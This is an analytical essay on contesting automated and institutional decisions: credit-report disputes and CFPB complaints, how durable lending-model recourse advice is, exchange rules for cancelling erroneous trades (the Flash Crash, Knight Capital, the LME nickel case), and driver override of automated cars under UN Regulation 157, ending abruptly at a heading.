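Credit and consumer reporting accounted for 5.8 million complaints in 2025, or 88 per cent of all complaints, up from roughly 155,000 in 2019. Complaints have continued to grow. Money Talks News, citing the agency's October report to Congress, gives a total of about 8,268,100 for July 2025 to June 2026.

These figures count complaints, not people. Someone with one wrong record can complain about up to four companies in a single session. *What States Can Do Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026), by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, says 5 million people complained about the credit bureaus in 2025, but that is the number of complaints.

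The CFPB's figures also don't count disputes, which people send directly to the bureaus. The group says tens of millions of people do so each year. ProPublica reports that the results of those disputes aren't public, so the CFPB's data cover only the smaller and more visible part of the system.

The CFPB attributes the growth in complaints partly to credit repair companies (which charge people to improve their credit reports), advice on social media, and people who complain repeatedly. It also blames large language models and AI agents, which it says let "bad actors" flood the system. AI may well have made complaining easier, but it can't explain the whole increase, since complaints had nearly tripled by 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

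Complaints also vary widely by state. In 2025 the CFPB received about one complaint for every 21 residents of Georgia and one for every 460 residents of Vermont, based on 2020 census populations. Errors are unlikely to be 22 times as common in Georgia, though debt problems and identity theft may be more common there. Organised filing, or word of mouth about how to complain, probably explains much of the gap.

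### Whether the disputed records are wrong

Lenders and credit bureaus say many of these people are trying to remove accurate records. American Banker reports the objection that consumers deny owing debts they do owe. This worry is reasonable because of the rule on unverified records. If a credit repair company sends thousands of copies of the same letter, some card issuers won't answer in time, and the bureaus must then delete accurate records of missed payments.

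If enough true records disappear, lenders can no longer distinguish some risky borrowers from safe ones. If 50 borrowers default instead of 30 in the example of 1,000 loans, the lender loses $250,000 and must either charge every borrower 2.5 per cent to cover the loss or lend to fewer people. Correcting a false record improves the lender's predictions and deleting a true one makes them worse, though the lending rule stays the same in both cases.

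How often this happens is unclear. American Banker notes that under President Biden the CFPB said the industry had offered no credible evidence that credit repair companies were behind the increase. In June 2026, under President Trump, the CFPB named those companies among the causes, along with new businesses that dispute accurate information to raise people's scores, but it did not estimate how many accurate records had been removed.

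The companies reported that in 2025 they returned about 469,800 complaints because they suspected the consumer of fraud, and 63,200 because an unauthorised third party was involved. Together these made up about 9 per cent of the complaints the agency sent them. One nationwide bureau accounted for more than 90 per cent of the suspected-fraud returns. Since people often complain about the same record to several bureaus, that concentration probably reflects how one company classifies complaints more than a difference in the complaints themselves. But companies can't easily recognise a third party that hides its involvement, so unauthorised third parties may be involved in more complaints than these figures show.

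There is also good evidence that many credit reports contain errors. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) cites a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study in which one in five consumers had a verified error and one in 20 had a serious one. If that still holds for the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files, about 40 million could make a justified complaint. The commission also reported that about four in five participants who filed disputes got some change to their report. But a change doesn't always prove an error, because the company that supplied the record may simply have failed to defend it.

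The more recent figures have the same problem. Companies closed 40 per cent of the credit reporting complaints sent to them in 2025 with "non-monetary relief", which usually means a change to the report. At the three nationwide bureaus, these closures rose from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025. But the CFPB found that companies had defined relief differently. ProPublica's *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers* reports that Experian and TransUnion gave relief to a substantially smaller share of people in 2025, although the total for all three bureaus rose. The percentages therefore depend partly on company policy and are no better than Medicare's overturn rate as a measure of how many records are wrong.

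The evidence is against treating most disputes as abuse. But it does not rule out that abuse is common among the newest complaints, because the error study is more than a decade old and complaints have multiplied since.

### Form letters on both sides

According to *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Goodwin, some credit bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, and consumers have turned to tools such as ChatGPT to write theirs. Wording is a poor test of whether a complaint is valid. A victim of identity theft may copy a template because she doesn't know how to write to a bureau, and a chatbot can write many differently worded letters disputing debts that people really owe.

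In its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), the CFPB identified nearly identical replies that bureaus had each used more than 1,000 times. Many consumers complained that a bureau had simply accepted the word of the company that supplied the record.

A standard reply can be good if the facts are the same. It is less convincing when Lena has sent a bank statement showing the payment and the reply doesn't mention it. A bureau could ask every consumer to identify the record, state what is wrong with it and attach any proof they have, instead of screening for repeated phrases. That would remove the most careless mass letters and help the card issuer find the mistake.

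### A stricter order of complaint

The CFPB has responded to the volume of complaints by making it harder to complain. Consumers must now verify an email address and a mobile number, and a relative who files for someone else must say so. People with a credit report problem must confirm that they disputed it with the credit bureau, and that the dispute is finished or 45 days have passed.

The agency says this restores the order the FCRA sets, in which people dispute first and complain afterwards. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, quoted by Americans for Financial Reform, replies that nothing in the law that created the CFPB requires people to go to the credit bureau first, and that they have a right to choose. JD Supra's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* notes that the new notice largely follows a trade group's suggestion. Trade groups also recommended monitoring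 or restricting repeated complaints from one internet address, which might stop a bot but could also block people who share a computer in a library or legal aid office.

Requiring people to go to the credit bureau first is reasonable in principle, since it can correct the record and the CFPB can't, but it is hard to prove that they went. Since 2020, about 90 per cent of complainants have said that they had already disputed the problem with the bureau. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed this for about 37 per cent and TransUnion for about 30 per cent, while Experian's rate matched or exceeded the rate consumers reported. The CFPB is considering letting bureaus return complaints from people who haven't disputed first. If it relied on the bureaus' records, most people complaining about Equifax or TransUnion could lose their review because of a disagreement over records. Giving every dispute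 a reference number would solve much of this problem.

Following this order also takes time. If a bureau takes its full 30 days to reject Lena's dispute, she can then complain to the CFPB, but by mid-2025 all three bureaus were taking more than 50 days on average to answer such complaints. She could wait 80 days or more, and by then she may have bought the car with a more expensive loan.

Complaints may now also reveal less about general problems. In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing what consumers write in their complaints. It argued, correctly, that the accounts were one-sided and unrepresentative, but ProPublica had used them to find patterns, such as a lending business in Wisconsin that charged 600 per cent interest. The agency still receives the accounts. However, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic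 Shift* (2026), it began only one public enforcement action in the year to June 2026, although its priorities still include violations by companies that supply credit records.

### When a new model overtakes the advice

Suppose Lena's record turns out to be correct, so she asks instead what she could change to get the loan. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) gives the standard definition of the counterfactual explanation that lenders could use for such advice. For a model *M* that refuses an applicant with data *x*, so that *M*(*x*) = 0, the explanation is:

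*xᶜ* = the *x′* that minimises *d*(*x*, *x′*), subject to *M*(*x′*) = 1

The function *d* measures how far the new data are from the old. The lender looks for the smallest change to the data that turns the refusal into an approval.

Suppose the lender's model works in thousands of dollars. Version 1 subtracts half of an applicant's debt from their income and approves anyone who scores at least 40. Lena earns 40 and owes 10, so she scores 35. If *d* is the total number of dollars she has to change, the smallest change that gets her approved is a $5,000 increase in income, because repaying a dollar of debt raises her score only half as much as earning another dollar.

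Lena takes on extra shifts for a year and raises her income to $45,000. Meanwhile, the lender has retrained its model on newer loans, in which people with debts defaulted more often. Version 2 of the model subtracts the whole debt and approves anyone whose score reaches 38.

| Lena's finances | Version 1 (needs 40) | Version 2 (needs 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Income 40, debt 10 | 35, refused | 30, refused |
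| Income 45, debt 10 | 40, approved | 35, refused |
| Income 42, debt 4 | 40, approved | 38, approved |

She did exactly what the lender advised, and it still refuses her a loan. Version 2 is more lenient for applicants without debts, who now need an income of only $38,000. It may also predict defaults better, in which case keeping version 1 permanently would mean making worse loans.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) cites earlier research in which advice failed after corrections to the data, the passage of time or a move to a different region. Data corrections are directly relevant to disputes because when one group of borrowers gets its records corrected and the lender retrains its model on them, the lender's earlier advice to other people may stop working.

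The advice can even stop working because people follow it. Suppose people in financial trouble tend to open many store cards, so the model gives higher scores to applicants with few cards. If hundreds of applicants close cards on the lender's advice, their scores will rise, but they will be no more likely to repay. Once the lender retrains the model on their loans, having few cards will count for less, and applicants who close cards later may not benefit.

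*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* calls advice performatively valid if it still works under the best model a lender could build after applicants have followed the advice. In its experiments, ordinary counterfactual explanations often failed this test because they targeted things that don't cause the outcome. So did causal recourse, which accounts for how changing one thing affects others. The results favour advice that would make Lena better able to repay, such as reducing her debt, over advice that would only improve her score.

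### Advice that survives, and who pays for it

A lender can also look for advice that would work under several possible future models. A well-known method is ROAR (Robust Algorithmic Recourse), which in simplified form chooses the *x′* that minimises:

[largest loss(*M′*(*x′*), 1) over all plausible models *M′*] + λ × *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The loss is high when a model would reject *x′*. The method looks for the plausible model that is worst for the applicant and tries to find an *x′* that even this model would approve. λ sets how much weight the method gives to keeping the change small.

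If versions 1 and 2 are the only plausible models, Lena needs to change her finances by $8,000 to satisfy both. She could raise her income by $2,000 and repay $6,000, as in the last row of the table. The original advice required only $5,000, so protection against retraining costs her 60 per cent more. If the lender never changes its model, she has done more than she needed to. The more possible models the lender includes, the more it will usually ask of her, and some applicants will find the safer advice out of reach. (The sums also treat a dollar of yearly income and a dollar of repaid debt as equally hard to find, which may be quite wrong for a nurse who can't get more shifts.)

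*RecourseBench* (2026), a project that reruns published methods, gives mixed support for such techniques. For ROAR, 36 of 72 results came within 15 per cent of the original figures. The results on whether advice stayed valid mostly agreed with the originals, but those on how much the advice required of applicants often didn't. The evidence that ROAR protects applicants is therefore better than the evidence on how much extra it requires of them.

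*RecourseBench* also retested SNS, which looks for a target whose close neighbours the model would also approve. Only 17 of 36 results matched the originals, partly because any difference from an original result of zero counted as a failure. On a set of German loan applications, none of the advice failed when the researchers retrained the model with one person left out. This is encouraging, but leaving out one person changes the data much less than a recession or a new group of customers would.

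All these methods make the applicant bear the burden of uncertainty that the lender creates. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* proposes sharing that burden through model multiplicity, the disagreement between equally good models that Freiesleben and colleagues treat as grounds for an objection. Suppose the lender finds a third model that is as accurate as version 2 but subtracts only 0.8 of the debt and approves at 37. With an income of $45,000 and a debt of $10,000, Lena scores exactly 37 and gets the loan. Before release, a lender could check how much of its earlier advice would still hold under each candidate model, much as manufacturers can compare candidate updates to medical devices.

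Sometimes no equally accurate model would approve applicants who followed the lender's advice. The lender could then promise to apply the old rule for a fixed period, say 12 months, to anyone who has followed it. Suppose the lender normally accepts a default risk of up to 5 per cent and the new model estimates Lena's at 7 per cent. If the lender would lose half of her $15,000 loan in a default, approving her adds $150 (0.02 × $7,500) to the expected loss it would normally accept. The lender could spread that over all its borrowers, whereas without the promise Lena would have to find another $3,000 herself. The promise becomes more expensive if thousands of people follow advice that doesn't make them more likely to repay, so the lender would have reason to choose its advice carefully and give it an expiry date.

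## Automated trading: when an exchange may cancel trades

Undoing a stock trade after half an hour can cost a lot of money to someone who had no part in the mistake, whereas a lender that has wrongly refused Lena can still offer her a loan months later. Computers carry out most trades. Within seconds of buying a stock, the firms that run them often resell it or hedge it with a second trade whose gains offset losses on the first. These firms therefore depend on each trade being final.

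Exchanges can still cancel trades made at plainly wrong prices, because a typing error or a faulty program could otherwise ruin a firm. When they cancel a trade, they decide who bears the loss.

### How a cancellation hurts a market maker

A market maker is a firm that offers to buy and sell a share throughout the day and earns the small difference between its two prices. Suppose a faulty program at another firm starts selling a share that normally costs $20 in bulk, and the price drops. The market maker's algorithm buys 10,000 shares at $18.00 and hedges a second later by selling 10,000 on another exchange at $18.05. The price soon returns to $20.

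Half an hour later, both exchanges cancel every trade priced at least 10 per cent away from $20. The market maker's purchase at $18.00 was exactly 10 per cent away, so it is cancelled, but its sale at $18.05 was 9.75 per cent away, so it stands. The market maker now owes 10,000 shares that it doesn't have, and must buy them at $20.

| | Both trades stand | Only the sale stands |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the shares | $180,000 | $200,000 |
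| Money from the sale | $180,500 | $180,500 |
| Result | $500 profit | $19,500 loss |

The firm with the faulty program gets its shares back and avoids a $20,000 loss, which the market maker bears instead. If *q* is the chance of such a cancellation, the market maker's expected profit from buying is:

(1 − *q*) × $500 − *q* × $19,500

This is negative when *q* is above 2.5 per cent. A market maker who thinks a cancellation is more likely than that should stop buying, and the price will then fall further. Uncertainty about cancellations can therefore make pricing errors larger.

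### The Flash Crash and the 60 per cent threshold

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint study by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their values moments before.

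The exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60 per cent or more away from the price before the crash, a threshold they chose afterwards. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010) explains that their rules let them cancel trades from 10 per cent away in an event of this size, but also let them choose any higher threshold. If a share had been trading at $40, a purchase at $16.00 was cancelled while one at $16.10 stood, and neither buyer could have known this when they bought. BATS, one of the exchanges, later said that the announcement of which trades would be cancelled took so long because the exchanges had to agree on the percentage.

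In the joint study, traders said that as prices fell they had to consider whether their data were wrong, how much they were losing, and whether exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with one side of a hedge. The regulators' staff concluded that uncertainty about cancellations can affect firms' willingness to supply liquidity, that is, to stand ready to buy and sell. Many traders also objected that the exchanges had cancelled only trades more than 60 per cent away from earlier prices, and had chosen that figure through a process outsiders couldn't follow.

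This evidence comes from interviews, and the traders had several worries at once, so we can't tell how much of their withdrawal came from the fear of cancellations. Some complained about too few cancellations rather than too many, but none of the traders could predict which trades would stand.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

In September 2010 the SEC approved new rules, initially as a trial, that removed most of the exchanges' discretion over the threshold for canceling trades. The exchanges would compare each trade with a reference price, usually the last price before the trades under review.

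| Shares affected within five minutes | Distance from the reference price at which exchanges cancel |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4, priced up to $25 | 10% |
| 1 to 4, priced above $25 and up to $50 | 5% |
| 1 to 4, priced above $50 | 3% |
| 5 to 19 | 10% |
| 20 or more | 30% |

The threshold is the overturn standard in these disputes. It is highest when many shares are affected, so more trades stand in a market-wide panic than after an error in one share. This is reasonable because a broad fall is more likely to reflect real selling, and cancelling thousands of trades would undo thousands of hedges.

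In the largest events, the exchanges could still choose the reference price and the period under review, and two commenters thought this discretion would defeat the purpose of the rules. BATS conceded that the rules didn't give complete certainty in advance, but called them a significant improvement. Another commenter warned that a trader could force an erroneous trade in one more stock to push an event into the 30 per cent category, and so keep trades that the exchanges would otherwise cancel.

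Four commenters wanted exchanges to correct the price and let the trade stand. In the $20 example, an exchange might raise the price of the market maker's purchase from $18 to $19. The market maker would then lose $9,500 on the two trades, but it wouldn't owe 10,000 shares in a market that was still moving. The weakness of this idea is that somebody has to decide the right price afterwards. The SEC approved the cancellation rules without this option and promised to keep looking at alternatives.

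### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In late July 2012 Knight Capital, a large American market maker, incorrectly installed new code in the software that sent its orders to exchanges. The new code set off an old, defective function that couldn't detect when Knight had filled an order, so the software kept sending more. On 1 August, according to the SEC, it sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

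City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reports that the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 shares but cancelled trades in only six. One of those affected was Wizzard Software, a tiny company whose shares rose to $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before. Because so many shares were involved, the 30 per cent threshold applied, and most of Knight's trades stood because they were much closer to normal prices. Knight sold the shares it had bought by accident and lost $440 million, or about $10 million a minute, as Popper (2012) calculated in the *New York Times*.

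Knight hadn't intended any of these trades, but the rules define an error by the trade's price. A firm that sold shares to Knight at 4 per cent above the usual price could not have known that a fault had caused the order, and may have used the money to buy something else. Making Knight pay for the losses its software caused also gives other firms a strong reason to test their own.

Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said that clear rules on which trades exchanges could cancel had given the market certainty, according to the law firm CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012). She was defending rules her own agency had approved, but the contrast with 2010 supports her, because in 2012 the exchanges didn't have to negotiate a percentage while everyone waited.

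Letting the trades stand preserved certainty, but Knight's losses from a single morning threatened its survival. The argument for letting them stand would have been weaker if many firms had faced ruin at the same time.

### The cancelled nickel trades

The London Metal Exchange (LME), the main market for industrial metals, believed it was in that position on 8 March 2022, when it cancelled about $12 billion of nickel trades. The price had soared because of a market squeeze, not an error by AI or any other software. In a squeeze, firms that have promised to deliver something at a low price rush to buy it as the price rises, and their buying drives the price higher.

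Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later penalised the LME in its *Final Notice* (2025), which attributes most of the volatility to the interaction between the LME and very large private contracts that the exchange couldn't see. The figures below come mostly from that notice and are in US dollars per tonne for delivery in three months.

| London time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 March, 1.00 am | Trading opens just under $30,000 |
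| 7 March, official close | $48,078 |
| 8 March, 4.49 am | $60,000; staff suspend the automatic price limits |
| 8 March, 6.08 am | $101,365 |
| 8 March, 6.33 am | $80,010 |
| 8 March, 8.15 am | The LME suspends nickel trading |
| 8 March, 12.05 pm | The LME cancels all nickel trades made since midnight |

### The exchange's argument about margin

The LME's clearing house, LME Clear, stands between every buyer and seller and guarantees each contract. To protect itself, it collects margin, a deposit that rises when the price moves against a firm. If a firm has agreed to deliver 1,000 tonnes of nickel and the price goes from $48,078 to $80,000, its position worsens by about $31.9 million, and it may have to pay roughly that much within an hour. A mining company might have plenty of nickel to deliver in three months and still be unable to raise the cash that quickly.

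LME Clear had already made record margin calls of $3.5 billion on Friday 4 March and $5.1 billion the following Monday, and several firms had paid late. Its chief executive said that if the trades of 8 March stood, he would have to base the next call on their prices. Lord Justice Males (2024), in *Elliott Associates LP & Anor v The London Metal Exchange & Anor*, puts that call at about $19.75 billion. According to Mining Weekly's *LME triumphs in lawsuit over cancelled nickel trades*, the LME argued that at least seven clearing members (the firms that deal directly with LME Clear) could have defaulted, starting a "death spiral". If firms default while owing nickel, someone has to buy replacement nickel, which can push up the price and cause more margin calls.

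### The traders' case

Elliott, a group of investment funds, had expected the price of nickel to rise. In 2021 it bought options to buy the metal at between $23,000 and $27,000 a tonne, and in the early hours of 8 March 2022 it agreed to sell at a large profit. Elliott took the LME to court, saying that the cancellation had cost it about $456 million. So did the trading firm Jane Street, which claimed about $15 million.

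*London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (Tobin and Desai, 2023) quotes Jane Street's position that traders should be able to trust an exchange to respect trades made in good faith. Elliott argued that the LME had no power to cancel the trades, gave it no chance to comment, and acted for an improper purpose. Elliott also said that the LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, hadn't investigated why the price was rising, realised that his own staff had suspended the price limits, or worked out when the market became disorderly.

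That last point matters because the cancellation also covered trades from early in the night, when nickel still cost less than $60,000. A rule like the American one, cancelling only trades at least 30 per cent from the previous close, would have let trades below about $62,500 stand. Traders could have worked out as they traded which trades might be cancelled. But the rule might not have saved the clearing members. If the margin call had shrunk in proportion to the price rise, it would still have been about $9 billion, far above Monday's record.

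The complaint about a hearing also has some force. The LME had nearly four hours between the suspension and the cancellation, enough time to invite short written comments. But Chamberlain would probably have learned little from them that he couldn't guess, since for every seller who wanted a trade to stand, there was a buyer who would have been glad to see it cancelled. An independent decision-maker might have done more for the traders, because the same group owns the LME and LME Clear, and the clearing house had a direct interest in avoiding defaults.

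### The rulings of 2023 and 2024

The High Court rejected both claims in November 2023. Swift and Bright (2023), in *R (Elliott Associates LP & Ors) v The London Metal Exchange*, stress that anyone trading on the LME accepts its rules by contract, including a rule that lets the exchange cancel a trade where it "considers it appropriate". EU law that Britain had kept required exchanges to be able to cancel trades in exceptional cases. The same legislation required transparent and non-discretionary rules for orderly trading, but it did not specify exactly when predictability should take priority over the emergency power, or the reverse.

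The two traders had criticised Chamberlain for considering the harm to particular members. The judges thought it hard to imagine anything more likely to make the nickel market disorderly than the failure of those members, and said the damage would have spread to other commodities.

Elliott appealed, but Jane Street didn't. The Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed Elliott's case in October 2024. City A.M.'s *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* quotes the court's view that the law required the LME to be able to cancel trades after an extreme price movement in a short time.

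On the LME, two parties first agree a price, and each gets a contract of sale backed by the clearing house only after the exchange has matched their details. This takes moments on the electronic platform, but Elliott had traded in the slower market between offices, and the exchange hadn't finished matching those trades. The High Court held that such an agreement wasn't yet property protected by human-rights law. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the Court of Appeal disagreed and held that it was, which bears on the finality of trades.

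Elliott still lost, because its property had always been subject to the LME's power to cancel, as Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains. A trader on the LME therefore has a right to the profit from a trade unless the exchange cancels the trade. The rulings make court decisions easier to predict, but a trader still can't tell when making a trade whether the exchange will later find a cancellation appropriate.

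### The regulator's penalty

In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9,245,900 over its controls on extreme price movements, which had failed before anyone considered cancelling trades. The amount reflected a 30 per cent discount for settling early, and the fine was the FCA's first against a British exchange of this kind.

The LME's system rejected trades priced outside set limits, called price bands. The bands were meant to keep trading orderly under stress, but the LME used them mainly to catch typing errors and runaway programs. If a trader confirmed that an unusual price was intended, staff let the trade through. The night team in Hong Kong had learned not to block genuine trades, so they widened the bands as the price climbed and finally switched them off. Within 80 minutes nickel had risen from $60,000 to over $101,000.

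The team didn't tell senior managers in London, and nobody had trained it to do so. A board member happened to wake up at about 5.30 am and saw the price on his phone. Managers didn't learn that the bands had been off until around 9 March, the day after they cancelled the trades. This confirms part of Elliott's complaint, though the courts had held the cancellation lawful.

According to the FCA, the price rose faster than it could have if the bands had worked as designed. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025) records the LME's reply that the FCA had not found that the bands could have prevented the underlying disorder. Both statements can be true, because working bands would have slowed the rise and given managers time to act, but firms would still have needed nickel.

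After the crisis, the LME limited daily price movements to 15 per cent. Under that limit, nickel could have risen from a close of $48,078 to at most about $55,300 the next day. The limit greatly reduces the risk of another mass cancellation, but a firm that urgently needs to buy may have to wait for days while its losses grow. The LME now also collects weekly reports on large private positions, which may do more to warn of a squeeze.

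### Price bands in the United States

American exchanges have used price bands for shares since 2013, under a scheme called Limit Up-Limit Down. During regular hours, the computers continually recalculate two limits:

lower limit = *R* × (1 − *p*)

upper limit = *R* × (1 + *p*)

*R* is the average price over the previous five minutes, and *p* is 5 per cent for most shares in large companies. For the $20 share, the limits are $19 and $21. The market maker's algorithm could not have bought at $18, so an exchange would have had no purchase to cancel. If trading is stuck at a limit for 15 seconds, the exchanges pause it for five minutes, which gives people time to find out whether a program has gone wrong.

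A commenter on the 2010 rules predicted that this approach would almost eliminate clearly erroneous trades, and the exchanges have since changed their rules to match. The new Texas Stock Exchange has aligned its *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026) with those of other American exchanges. Under these rules, a trade inside the bands stands except in limited circumstances. An exchange might still review one if, for example, a technical fault had stopped it from applying the correct bands.

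Where a review is still possible, the thresholds of 10, 5 and 3 per cent usually apply, and they double outside regular trading hours. A firm normally has 30 minutes after the trade to request a review. A senior exchange official then decides, generally within another 30 minutes. The losing side can usually appeal to a panel that includes people from trading firms, within 30 minutes of hearing the result. It cannot appeal if the official finds that so many trades are affected that the market needs an immediate final decision. By comparison, a Medicare patient has about two months to begin an appeal.

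Price bands prevent most disputes over trades, but they don't protect a firm from all its mistakes. Knight could still lose a large sum by overpaying 3 per cent for millions of shares. Bands also block some genuine trades when news has changed what a company is worth. The LME's staff faced that problem in 2022 and responded by turning the bands off.

### Trading through the night

The next change concerns trading at night, when there are fewer buyers and sellers and one large order can move the price a long way. In April 2026 the SEC approved Nasdaq's plan to open 23 hours a day, five days a week. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026) states that Nasdaq intends to rely on its clearly erroneous rules in the night session. FindKnowDo's *NYSE Arca Files Plan for 23/5 Overnight Trading* describes a rival exchange's similar plan for trading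 from 9 pm to 4 am. A smaller exchange, 24X, has until 27 December 2026 to file its own plan, according to PolicyRisk's *24X Exchange Gets Seven Extra Months to Invent Night Trading*.

The exchanges that run the LULD Plan, the formal agreement behind Limit Up-Limit Down, expect the new overnight hours to begin on 6 December 2026 and have proposed price bands for the same date. The bands would be much wider than the daytime ones, at 20 per cent above and below two reference prices, the official close and the last sale as of 7.45 pm, according to FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*. Shares that closed at $1 or more would also have a minimum band width of $3. If that applies in each direction, a $5 share could trade between $2 and $8.

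Automatic pauses would not apply at night. The exchange that lists a share could halt trading in it for the rest of the session, but only if someone was awake, informed and authorised to act, and the LME had no such person in 2022.

Wide bands could also bring back the disputes that narrow ones have mostly ended. Suppose a share closes at $40 and is still at that price at 7.45 pm, so the overnight bands are $32 and $48. If the exchanges apply the doubled thresholds at night, they could cancel trades at $44 or above. An algorithm might buy shares at $46 at 2 am, inside the bands, and resell them at $43.90 when the price begins to fall. The exchange could then cancel the purchase but not the sale. Setting the cancellation threshold at the edge of the bands would prevent this, but firms would have to accept mistakes of up to 20 per cent.

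## Automated cars: when the driver may override the system

A driver who disagrees with an automated car may have only a second or two to override it. A swerve on a motorway cannot be undone, unlike a trade, which an exchange can cancel by returning the shares and the money.

Engineers sort automated driving into levels. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. From level 3 upwards, the driver may stop watching while the system drives under certain conditions. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers a level 3 system called automated lane keeping. The system works only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice means motorways.

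The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a record of proposed amendments, lists later changes on subjects such as data recording and lane changes by heavy vehicles, but describes no changes to the override rules. Governments are due to vote in March 2027 on a further amendment, which according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) concerns safety management and cars that cross borders.

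### Which actions override the car

Under the regulation, an override is an input from the driver that takes priority over the system while the system is still active. Some overrides also switch the system off.

| What the driver does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Turns the wheel with enough force for long enough | The driver's steering takes priority and the system switches off |
| Brakes harder than the system | The driver's braking takes priority. The system switches off if the driver is also holding the wheel; otherwise it keeps steering and asks the driver to take over |
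| Presses the accelerator | As with braking, except that the input need not take priority and can't make the system breach its other requirements, such as a safe following distance |
| Switches on the indicator | The system asks the driver to take over |
| Uses the off switch | The system switches off, provided the driver has control of the steering |

The steering threshold is meant to prevent accidental overrides, since a driver can nudge the wheel with a knee or while reaching for a drink. The regulation requires a minimum force and duration but gives no figures. Each manufacturer chooses its own and must justify them to the technical service, the body that tests the car for approval. The threshold must also vary with the driver's attentiveness, which the car detects by checking whether the driver is looking at the road or mirrors, or has their head turned towards the driving task. Presumably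 an attentive driver needs less force, though the regulation leaves that to the manufacturer.

A driver who turns the wheel hard enough takes control at once, without having to show that the system was wrong. If the required force is too low, an accidental nudge can steer the car. If it is too high, a driver who has seen debris loses time pulling against the system, and at 130 km/h the car travels 18 metres in half a second. If manufacturers choose the force, they can suit it to the car, but someone who switches between two makes can't know in advance how hard to pull.

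### When the car may resist the driver

The introduction to the United Nations regulation says that the driver can always override the system. Under a later clause, however, the system may weaken or block the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision.

Suppose Marta is reading while her car drives itself at 130 km/h. She looks up, mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, and pulls the wheel left, towards a car alongside her. The regulation allows the system to block her steering but doesn't require it to, so another manufacturer's car might let her steer. The system may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed. In a severe failure, manufacturers may handle overrides differently if they declare how and the technical service assesses it.

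The exception depends on what counts as an imminent collision risk. The regulation defines it as a collision that the car can't avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared (m/s²), which is firm but well short of an emergency stop on a dry road. Leaving out reaction time, the distance at which the risk becomes imminent is:

distance = (difference in speed)² ÷ (2 × 5 m/s²)

At 130 km/h, or about 36 metres a second, this gives 130 metres for a stationary queue but only 19 metres for a lorry travelling ahead at 80 km/h. Marta could therefore move in 50 metres behind the lorry without triggering the exception, but not behind the queue.

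The exception's weakness is that the system may be wrong about the danger. Marta might be steering around a tyre that the sensors have missed, while the system misclassifies a sheet of plastic in the next lane as a vehicle. It could then block the only manoeuvre that would have kept her safe. The exception is worth having only if it prevents more crashes than it causes. But it is narrowly worded and applies only when the system has detected a collision that the driver's input would cause, so the system can't resist a driver who merely wants to go slower or leave at a different exit.

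### Opposite orders over Überlingen

Aviation had to settle a similar conflict after a collision near Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on crossing courses at the same height. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals between aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

The air traffic controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations and noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision. He told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board died.

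The German accident investigators reported in 2004 that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew had kept descending against the TCAS command. They also criticised the international rules on TCAS as incomplete and partly contradictory. By then the International Civil Aviation Organization had changed its procedures, and since 2003 pilots have had to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is responding to TCAS, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's flight path until the conflict is over.

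TCAS commands take priority here mainly because they are coordinated between the two aircraft. The Boeing's crew acted correctly, and their action was fatal only because the other crew did something different. A TCAS command protects people only if each crew can predict that the other will obey.

That reason hardly applies to cars, because Regulation No. 157 doesn't require them to agree on manoeuvres with one another. A driver who overrides the system therefore isn't breaking an arrangement that the next car depends on. TCAS also only advises pilots, who still fly the aircraft and can disobey, whereas a car can physically resist the driver. Pilots train for these commands, and the two crews had 36 seconds between the command and the collision, while Marta may have been reading until a second before she grabbed the wheel.

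A driver can sometimes see what the car's sensors have missed, whereas the controller in Zurich was following the aircraft on a radar screen. Drivers' lack of training and time therefore may not justify giving the car even more authority than TCAS. The narrower lesson from Überlingen is that people need to know before an emergency which instruction prevails. A driver who has never heard of the clause on blocked inputs may waste time struggling with the wheel.

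### Ten seconds to take over

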